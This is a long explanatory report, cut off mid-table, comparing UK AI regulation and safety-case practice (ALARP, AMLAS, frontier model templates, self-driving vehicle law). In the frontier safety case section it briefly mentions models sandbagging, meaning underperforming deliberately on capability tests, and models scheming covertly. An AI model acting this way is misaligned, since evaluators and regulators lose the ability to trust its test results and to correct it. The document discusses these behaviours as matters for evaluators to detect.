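# How the UK Handles AI Safety and Risk in High-Stakes Uses, Compared with the United States and Singapore

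## The UK's framework and what "safety-first" means

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). A hospital, bank or factory that uses an AI system answers to the same regulators as before, mostly under the same laws. Parliament has written special rules for a few uses, most clearly for self-driving vehicles. The government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It tests models with their developers' consent and cannot compel anyone to hand one over.

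British rules often treat the developer, who builds a model or system, differently from the deployer, who uses it on patients, customers or the public. When a hospital buys a tool that reads scans, the hospital is the deployer and the company that trained the tool is the developer. The difference matters most in high-stakes deployment, which means a use of AI in which an error can kill, injure, detain, impoverish or wrongly refuse someone, or disrupt an essential service. Ranking emergency calls is one example. British law has no single category for such uses, but many separate regimes each cover some of them.

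### The 2023 white paper

The UK's framework dates from 29 March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. A white paper states policy and has no legal force. This one, whose title signalled ministers' priorities, remains the reference point for British AI policy two governments later. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use in* (2023) that the paper introduced no new legislation or regulator. The firm thought one line summarised it best: "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation."

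Ministers avoided a fixed legal definition of AI, on which experts do not agree, and described it by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. Data Protection Report (2023), a legal blog, explains adaptivity as the ability to infer, through training, patterns that people often cannot easily see and that the programmers did not envisage. Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. These traits create legal difficulties because an adaptive system may give a result that nobody can readily explain, and an autonomous one may act in a way that nobody chose, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. A model that learned from past loans whom to refuse, and that issues refusals unsupervised, has both traits, while a spreadsheet formula for calculating interest has neither.

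The white paper's second decision was to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It gave the example of a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop, which should not face the same rules as a similar one used as part of a medical diagnosis, even if both run on the same model. Ministers also declined to label whole sectors as high-risk, because an AI system in a power station might only look for scratches on machinery. Data Protection Report observed that the government did not try to define high-risk uses in advance, whereas the European Union lists them in its AI Act. British deployers therefore have more freedom, but they have to work out which existing laws apply to their systems and how strictly.

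Ministers gave regulators five principles instead of detailed rules. The law firm Macfarlanes lists them in *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* The examples here illustrate how each principle might apply.

- Safety, security and robustness: a warehouse robot should stop when its camera fails, and an outsider should not be able to take control of it.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: a patient should be able to learn that software helped to read a scan, and the doctor should know roughly what the software bases its findings on.
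- Fairness: a recruitment tool should not mark down applicants because of their sex or race.
- Accountability and governance: a bank should be able to name the manager who answers for its lending model.
- Contestability and redress: someone who loses a benefit because of an automated check should have a way to challenge the decision and get it corrected.

The UK uses principles-based regulation, in which each existing regulator applies general aims in its own field, in place of one detailed AI law. The principles do not legally bind companies or regulators. A bank can break the law by violating the Equality Act or the financial regulator's rules, but not by violating the fairness principle alone. The principle at most influences how the regulator interprets and enforces those requirements. The government initially expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to have due regard to the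 principles, but it has not done so. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker asked for a short law giving existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles, and warned against repeating the Online Safety Act, which took so many years to pass that the technology had moved on.

### Who regulates high-stakes uses

How much protection a person gets depends heavily on which regulator covers the use of AI and what powers Parliament gave that regulator, usually long before modern AI existed.

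| High-stakes use | Main regulator | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and robots at work | Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Inspect workplaces, stop dangerous work, prosecute | Runs no general scheme for approving AI products before use |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Hold medical devices, including software, to safety requirements; restrict or withdraw them | Does not cover software without a medical purpose |
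| Loans and insurance | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | License firms, set rules for them, fine them, order compensation | Generally cannot reach a developer that only sells software to banks |
| Decisions that use personal data, in any sector | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Demand information, order an organisation to stop using data, fine it | Cannot act where a system uses no personal data |
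| Discrimination, in any sector | Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Investigate, issue notices, take or support court cases | Cannot impose fines |

The MHRA and the FCA control entry to their markets, directly or through bodies they oversee, so a firm has to satisfy the regulator or one of those bodies before it sells a diagnostic tool or starts lending. The ICO and the EHRC mostly act after a complaint or an investigation, and both cover the entire economy with limited staff. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has no sector regulator and deals only with these two and the employment tribunals. Several bodies also share oversight of how the police use AI. Nobody has to approve hiring or policing software before it is used, although a wrongly refused job or a wrongful arrest can be as serious for the person affected as many of the errors the MHRA exists to prevent.

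Ministers have mostly tried to close such gaps by writing to regulators. On 28 January 2026 the technology secretary asked 19 of them to each publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The results are arriving one regulator at a time. In its *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), published in July, the UK government promised guidance from the HSE on how health and safety law applies to AI, robotics and autonomous systems. It also reported multi-year funding for the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme in which makers of AI medical devices work through regulatory problems with the agency before a full launch. Both measures are useful, but neither gives a regulator any power it lacked in 2023.

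The argument for this arrangement is that existing regulators know their sectors. The MHRA understands the harm a missed tumour can do and the FCA understands the harm a bad loan can do, while a new AI regulator would have to learn both from scratch. Sector regulators are also well placed to see harm that comes mainly from the way a hospital or bank uses a system. They are less well placed if the harm comes from the underlying general-purpose model, which thousands of deployers buy from the same few companies. Each regulator then sees only part of the problem, and none has authority over the model itself. The debate about whether Britain needs an AI law has largely been about harm from these shared models.

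### Two ideas inside "risk alignment"

Policy documents and company presentations sometimes use the phrase "aligning AI with risk", which conflates two ideas. Risk alignment properly means matching the strictness of safeguards to the risk of a particular use. Regulators and deployers are responsible for this, and the white paper calls it a proportionate approach. In the technical sense, alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, which the engineers who train these systems have not solved.

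Aligning a model and matching its safeguards to the stakes are separate tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the other. Suppose a bank asks for a model that keeps defaults as low as possible, and gets one. The model is aligned with the bank's request, but it may reject nearly everyone from a poor district, and if nobody checks its rejections, the safeguards are too weak for the stakes. Now suppose a research model ignores its instructions during an experiment on a computer with no outside connection. This is a failure of alignment, but light safeguards may still be proportionate because the model can do little damage from there. The same model would need far stricter safeguards if it had access to a hospital's prescribing system.

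British sector regulators focus almost entirely on risk alignment. They ask what happens when a system goes wrong and who will catch the error. Most lack both the staff and the access to examine why a large model behaves as it does, and AISI exists partly to supply that expertise.

### The AI bill that did not arrive

The white paper assumed that regulators could handle AI use by use. Less than a year later, in its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government conceded that this might not be enough for the most capable models. It kept the five principles non-statutory and asked the main regulators to set out their plans by the end of April. But it wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate, once the risks were better understood, and it sketched what binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems might look like. It set no date for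 legislation, and ministers wanted first to see whether companies' voluntary commitments would be enough.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme of new laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. On 26 July the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government remained committed to AI legislation. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further* (2025) quoted his statement more than a year later, when there was still no bill.

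Tech Monitor, citing The Guardian, reported that ministers had meanwhile dropped a first, narrow bill on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in favour of a broad one that would also cover copyright. The change delayed legislation by at least a year. The narrow bill would have affected a few companies. Adding copyright brought in the dispute between AI developers and the creative industries over the use of books, music and images for training. That dispute has little to do with safety, and the two sides have found it hard to compromise.

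By January 2026, ministers would no longer confirm that an AI bill was coming. When an MP asked for a timetable, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate" on legislation for future sessions and that a range of existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 covered cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but did not include a standalone AI bill (Joe Jones of the privacy association IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

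### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The speech did contain a bill to make regulators friendlier to new products. Its name in UK Parliament's list of bills for the session is the Regulating for Growth Bill, though ministers and journalists have used slightly different names. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to this bill and to AISI's work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

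The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) describe two main parts, one of which would strengthen the growth duty, an existing obligation on many regulators to take economic growth into account. Listed regulators, including the HSE, would get a statutory mandate to "prioritise growth without undermining their important core functions". Ministers would gain a power to issue steers on what growth means in each regulator's field, and regulators would have to report on what they had done.

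The other part would create powers for sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products in real conditions. The government could relax or suspend existing laws for the length of a trial and, if the trial went well, quickly make the change permanent. The notes list AI-enabled medical devices and autonomous ships as candidates. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* describes a cross-economy scheme called the AI Growth Lab, which would bring several regulators together to test products that span their fields.

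Ministers insist that the bill "is not about deregulation" and promise strict safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights during trials. A well-run sandbox could improve safety by giving the regulator evidence from real use. The growth duty's effect on safety is harder to judge. An HSE inspector who must prioritise growth without weakening safety can easily do both when the two aims don't conflict. But when a firm argues that a further safety measure would delay a product by a year, the inspector's decision may depend on the wording of the duty and of the minister's steer.

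That wording had still not appeared by late November. The progress report of July 2026 called the bill "upcoming". In September HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027, and on 25 November Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the bill as proposed. The same article reported a drive to cut the administrative costs of regulation by 25 per cent, or £5.6 billion a year, before the end of the Parliament. The target covers paperwork and does not specify the number of legal duties. But in safety regulation, inspectors use some of that paperwork to judge whether a risk is under control.

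### How far "safety-first" is accurate

"Safety-first" is an odd label for a government that calls its policy "pro-innovation" and answers questions about AI law with a growth bill. Yet in February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found, in its report on large language models, that policy had shifted too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety. The committee urged ministers to give more weight to economic opportunity and to nearer risks, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

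Both descriptions were fair because they concerned different things. The committee was describing the months around November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up the institute that became AISI. "Safety" then meant mainly the danger of catastrophe from future frontier models. The white paper dealt with ordinary uses of AI across the economy, where ministers mainly wanted to avoid burdening business. Britain could spend heavily on studying the most serious risks while placing few new obligations on anyone.

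The "safety-first" label is accurate for some sectors. Employers had a legal duty to control risks to workers and the public long before AI, and that duty applies equally to robots that learn. Medical devices and self-driving vehicles must also meet safety requirements before they enter general use. The label is also accurate for the testing of frontier models, where Britain acted before other governments and built a technically skilled body, though that body depends on the companies' goodwill.

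The UK's framework as a whole is not safety-first. Developers of AI models have no general duty to test them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or hold back a release. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stated that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Ministers answer that existing regulations apply at the point of use. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records one minister also citing new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Ana Maria Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could* (2026) reports that on 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more practical reason for not legislating, which was that a British AI law could cut the country off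 from the newest models.

In October 2026, however, the government tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services from hacking. Elle Smith, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, the state will for the first time have a statutory power specifically over AI developers, which it could use without their agreement. Developers would still have no standing duty to make their models safe.

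## Safety cases and tolerable risk

Unlike the developers of AI models, employers have a general duty of safety. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to protect their workers, and anyone else affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer that fails to do this commits a crime, and in court it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. HSE reasons that because the Act sets a goal and lets employers decide how to meet it, it applies whatever technology a workplace uses.

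A 1949 court ruling and the risk limits that HSE has published since 1988 define what the duty requires. Companies in the most dangerous industries use a written argument, called a safety case, to show that they have met it. British researchers now apply safety cases to AI, including frontier models, whose dangers lie mostly outside the workplace.

### When a risk is low enough

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a Court of Appeal case about an accident in a coal mine. The court considered whether the mine's owner should have made an underground roof secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

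Under the Edwards test, an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevents. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts this with an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which would reject any precaution whose cost exceeded its benefit. Once the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate, safety specialists call the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE warns its own staff that people will sometimes come to harm from this remaining risk.

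The legal basis is weaker than the guidance suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates the 1974 Act. HSE concedes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, so its inspectors have used rules of thumb.

Most employers never do this calculation. Where recognised good practice exists, such as a guard over a moving blade, HSE expects employers to follow it or show that their alternative works at least as well. Inspectors go back to first principles when good practice does not exist or does not fit, and HSE gives new technology as an example. Much of the AI used at work is in that position. An employer who lets a trained model control an industrial press has few standards to cite and must make its own case for safety.

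The outer limits come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, which sorts risks into three regions.

- Unacceptable: a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk. Barring exceptional reasons, no benefit justifies it.
- Tolerable: anything between those limits and 1 in a million, provided the risk is ALARP.
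- Broadly acceptable: below 1 in a million a year, for workers and public alike. Inspectors would not usually ask for more, though an employer must still take any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

A company that poses a 1 in 15,000 risk to the public is therefore within the upper limit, but it must still show that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further. For comparison, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and about 1 in 389,000 service workers died at work in 1999/2000.

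The figures are old, but HSE still uses them. HSE states that the framework and its principles "have not altered". HSE (2025) was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors in June 2025 but did not intend to change those principles.

HSE never meant the limits as rigid benchmarks, and it admits that they rarely matter in practice, because a danger that large usually causes a public outcry first. Industry has not always used them well, a problem that risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. The limits concern the risk of death. For major industrial sites, HSE also regards an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Wrongly refused loans and wrongful arrests fall outside the 1974 Act, and the framework sets no limit for them.

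### A worked example

In an invented example, a chemical works uses an AI system to control its process, and 10,000 people live nearby. Each of them faces a 1 in 20,000 risk of being killed by the plant each year. A shut-off independent of the AI system would cut that yearly risk to 1 in 50,000. It would cost £9 million and last five years.

The company should expect 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5 deaths a year without the shut-off and 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2 with it. The shut-off therefore prevents 0.3 deaths a year, or 1.5 over its working life. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. At a rounded £2 million per death, the benefit is £3 million, a third of the shut-off's cost.

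An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the shut-off. Under ALARP, the company has to ask whether a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987: costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public. The table applies these figures to the invented shut-off and to two variants that save the same 1.5 lives.

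| Whom the safeguard protects | Yearly risk of death, before and after | Multiple of benefit | Most the company must spend | Is £9 million grossly disproportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 neighbours | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000 | 10 | £30 million | No |
| 10,000 workers | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000 | 3 | £9 million | No, but only just |
| 1,000,000 members of the public | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 5 million | 2 | £6 million | Yes |

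The neighbours' risk is half the upper limit for the public, so the table lists it as high. HSE does not say exactly where "high" begins, and the company could argue for a lower multiple, but the multiple would have to be below three for the company to avoid paying. For workers, the same risk is only a twentieth of their upper limit. The company would probably still have to pay, because HSE's unrounded value of a life raises the benefit to £3.4 million and the ceiling to £10.2 million. In the last row, a million people each face a risk below the broadly acceptable line, and the company may decline to pay.

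The company would need good data to justify rejecting the safeguard. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that the inputs to a cost-benefit analysis can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has used the most pessimistic values, a cost less than three times the ceiling is not compelling evidence that the safeguard is unreasonable, and £9 million is only 1.5 times the £6 million ceiling. A cost-benefit analysis also cannot excuse an intolerable risk. If the neighbours' risk had started at 1 in 5,000, the company would have had to reduce it or, in all but exceptional circumstances, close the plant.

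### What goes into a safety case

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A short case for a driverless warehouse truck, also invented, might have these parts.

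- Claim: the truck can work among staff without an unacceptable risk of injuring them.
- Argument: the truck could hit someone because it fails to detect them, or because it detects them and does not stop in time. If both are rare enough, and there is no other way for it to hit anyone, the claim holds.
- Evidence: detection tests on people who are crouching, carrying boxes or standing in poor light; braking distances with a full load; near misses from a supervised trial.
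- Operating context: one building, dry floors, a low speed limit, and trained adults in bright jackets.

A safety case differs from a checklist, such as the process checks that Singapore favours, because it must include an argument for why the evidence is enough. The context matters just as much. If the company lets a school group tour the warehouse, tests on adults in bright jackets no longer support the claim, even though the truck has not changed.

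Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, though many accounts begin their history with Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. On 6 July 1988 the platform's night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that operators should have to demonstrate to a regulator that they had identified and controlled the major hazards on each platform. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this law, and an operator may not run an installation until HSE has accepted its safety case. Car makers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted the method, and the NHS requires clinical safety cases for software.

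### Systems that learn

Machine learning complicates one part of this. An engineer can inspect the brakes of the warehouse truck, but no line of its software defines what a person looks like. The truck's vision model learned this from examples, so the examples are part of the design and a gap in them is a design fault. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. Much British research on safety cases takes place at York.

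AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development: defining the component's role in the larger system, setting its safety requirements, gathering data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. For the truck, the team would first turn "do not hit people" into a requirement on the vision model, such as a detection rate at a given distance. It would then check that the training images include people crouching or half hidden behind shelves, and keep a separate set of images for verification. At each stage the team records what it did and why that was sufficient. This takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detecting emergency braking system, counts 34 separate pieces of safety evidence.

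*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is limited by its assumption of offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples and then freeze it before use. This assumption fits a pedestrian detector well but a chatbot poorly, because developers train chatbots largely on unlabelled text and users set them tasks that nobody listed in advance.

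HSE does not require AMLAS or anything like it for AI at work. Its position is that employers must carry out a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, including cyber threats, and then reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates this position to January 2026. At a board meeting that month, HSE (2026) recorded that inspectors were alert to employers' use of AI, but that the law makes employers responsible for identifying and managing the risks.

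Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 AI use cases, from software that predicts equipment failures to systems that control machinery or monitor workers. HSE hopes AI will eventually be "no longer novel" and that employers will manage it like any other risk. That depends on agreed benchmarks, which are still in development, and on guidance that HSE plans to publish in 2026/27.

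With support from AISI, HSE has examined how AI affects safety at sites where a major accident is possible. It is also investigating "cognitive offloading" in such industries, meaning people's tendency to leave their thinking to a machine. This research is relevant because an employer may well argue that a risk is ALARP on the grounds that an operator checks every recommendation the AI system makes. If operators stop checking after a few months of good recommendations, the risk assessment will still include a safeguard that is no longer in place.

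The armed forces have gone further than civilian regulators in writing rules specifically for AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, is a directive to the ministry's own organisations. According to *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the directive requires defence AI to comply with national and international law and follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also covers safety, security and assurance (checking and reporting a system's claimed properties) throughout a system's life.

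UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has added a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says also indicates to suppliers what evidence the ministry will expect from them. The ministry's conditions can matter as much as a statute to companies that sell to the armed forces, though other companies can ignore them. However, the ministry is also judging its own compliance.

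### An inability argument for a frontier model

AISI made safety cases for frontier models one of its research topics in 2024. That November, AISI staff and researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a detailed template. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model will not help people carry out cyberattacks. It uses an "inability" argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards.

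1. The developer claims that releasing the model in a stated way creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The claim contains no number, because Goemans and colleagues judged that nobody could yet evaluate numerical risk limits for frontier AI reliably.
2. The developer divides cyberattacks into known and novel kinds. It can test the model on known kinds. For novel ones it offers monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.
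3. For known attacks, the developer describes who might use the model, how, and against what. In the template's example, a person with no technical training finds and exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest scenarios, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
4. The developer turns each scenario into tests. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Experiments or expert estimates show how well novices and cybersecurity apprentices would do with only an internet search, and these results set the pass marks.
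5. Testers run the exercises. The model may work alone, under human supervision, or as an assistant to volunteers. If it cannot lift a novice to an apprentice's level, the result supports the claim.
6. The developer shows that the low score is genuine. Testers may have tried too little, so they give the model tools, better prompts and extra training on similar tasks. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and extra training is a partial check on that too.

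Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, to its steps. Harm from a novel attack could spread faster than the monitors can respond. A company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and it cannot recall one whose files anyone can download. Testers under pressure to release a model might choose exercises that it does badly. Hostile states may hold private collections of software flaws that they could use to train the model further than any tester did.

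A sceptic can use this list to say exactly which step is weak, which is hard to do with a company's general assurance that it has tested its model thoroughly. The template cannot show that a developer has identified every relevant scenario, and the paper calls this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

### Paperwork, missing numbers and open settings

The best-known failure of a British safety case involved an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger,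 which was fuel close to a very hot pipe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, although some AI researchers have since revived the idea.

Feakins and colleagues call documents like the Nimrod one "paper safety" and think the same problem could arise in frontier AI. Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases start too late, mostly examining a finished model and inferring that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout design, and that crash-free tests are only one part of the proof. They want a case that begins before training, covers the choice of data and methods, and continues until the developer retires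 the model. A log would record every hazard, and a named person would accept the remaining risk. They also fault the cyber template for resting its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

Much of this is fair, though Goemans and colleagues openly limited their template to release decisions and expected later cases to cover training. A longer case would not necessarily be more honest. The Nimrod safety case came from the same engineering tradition that Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to learn from. An offshore operator must at least satisfy HSE, which can reject its case and keep the platform shut. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their own safety policies, but no British body has the power to reject one.

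The ALARP calculation also needs failure rates, which are not available for frontier models. In an example from HSE's checklist, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years, eliminating the risk is worth about £9,300 in 2003 prices, and the company might reasonably have to spend £93,000. If the chance were actually 1 in 1,000 a year, the spending figure would rise to £9.3 million. Engineers can estimate how often a plant will explode from long records of how valves, pumps and pipes perform, but nobody has such a record for a new model's part in a catastrophe.

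Feakins and colleagues add that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, since a developer may stop once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the developer could never stop on that basis. Other parts of HSE's framework address the problem better. Under serious uncertainty, regulators may give more weight to how bad the outcome would be than to how likely it is. They may also forbid an activity that nobody can control with confidence, as Britain did in 1967 with 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, though HSE says such bans are rare.

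Defenders of the method can reply that British safety regulation has never relied mainly on numbers, since HSE settles most questions by good practice and judgement. They can add that a qualitative argument with its weak points marked is better than a precise figure that nobody believes. Goemans and colleagues defend their template on similar grounds. Developers already rely on test results to call their models safe, they argue, and writing the reasoning down exposes it to challenge. Some rates can also be measured. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, cut the rate of scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. But this is a rate of behaviour in experiments, and nobody knows how to convert it into deaths a year. For self-driving vehicles, by contrast, Parliament was able to use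 a careful and competent human driver as its standard.

The missing context is harder to replace. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that frontier models are usually deployed widely, to many users who interact with them in an open-ended way. The warehouse truck operated in one building under a speed limit. Deployers can restore some of that context. A hospital that uses a general model only to draft discharge letters has a fixed task, known staff and a doctor who signs each letter, so it can write a safety case for that use. It will need evidence from the developer, which it may not get. No deployer's safety case will cover a stranger who asks the same model for help with a cyberattack.

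An inability argument partly avoids this difficulty, because a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe in that respect wherever people use it. But the argument holds only while the model lacks the ability. Goemans and colleagues wrote with the models of 2024 in mind, and the leading models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue either that safeguards will contain it or that it will behave well despite its abilities. Both arguments depend on who is using the model and what it can access.

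## Self-driving vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets the terms on which a vehicle may drive itself on the roads of Great Britain. It followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, public bodies that recommend legal reforms. Most of the Act is not yet in force, and ministers plan to bring in the rest in late 2027.

Traffic law had to change because it assumes a human driver who can be prosecuted for offences such as driving through a red light. If software drives through the light, prosecuting the owner in the front seat would punish someone who was not driving, and the company that wrote the software has committed no driving offence. The Act therefore divides the driver's duties among several people and companies.

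### The careful and competent driver

To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that nobody is watching the road in order to intervene immediately. A car that steers and brakes for itself but needs its owner to keep watch fails the test, even if its maker calls it self-driving. Once the relevant section is in force, it will be a crime to market such a car in a way likely to make drivers think it can safely drive itself.

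"Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, and "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. Ministers must explain in a statement of safety principles how they will judge safety. The Act sets two aims for the statement. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026* quotes a lawyer who lists the addition of the first aim among the main changes to the bill after its introduction in November 2023. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

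The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, sets out ten draft principles. Many resemble advice to a learner driver: obey the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and take care around cyclists and pedestrians. Others are specific to automated vehicles. A vehicle should recognise the limits of what it was designed to do, and its design should suit the place where it operates. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a fleet that protected car passengers but injured more cyclists could fail to meet the principles.

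The department chose careful and competent drivers as the benchmark, rather than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Act's wording is safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of such drivers, but the draft adopts only the lower level, equivalence.

### Who takes over the driver's duties

The transport secretary authorises individual features of a vehicle for particular places and conditions. A car that passes the test on motorways but fails it in towns would be authorised for motorways only. The authorisation also states whether the feature needs a person in the vehicle who can take over.

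Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the software developer. This company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test while it is authorised. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

If the feature needs a person who can take over, that person is known in the Act as the user-in-charge. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. The immunity does not cover a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car and being sober. It also ends if the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and the warning period runs out. The warning must be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must deal safely with a failure to respond.

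A vehicle that needs nobody in charge, such as a driverless taxi, must have a licensed operator, which detects and responds to problems during the journey. The operator is the deployer, and may be a different company from the self-driving entity. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

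The transport secretary must monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform and publish a report every year. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction. Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. The inspectors can demand evidence, search premises and seize equipment.

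### One crash under the full Act

In an invented example, a car has a feature authorised for motorways in any weather. One wet evening its owner switches it on and stops watching the road. The car does not recognise a broken-down van in its lane and hits it, seriously injuring the van's driver.

| Who | What they answer for | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
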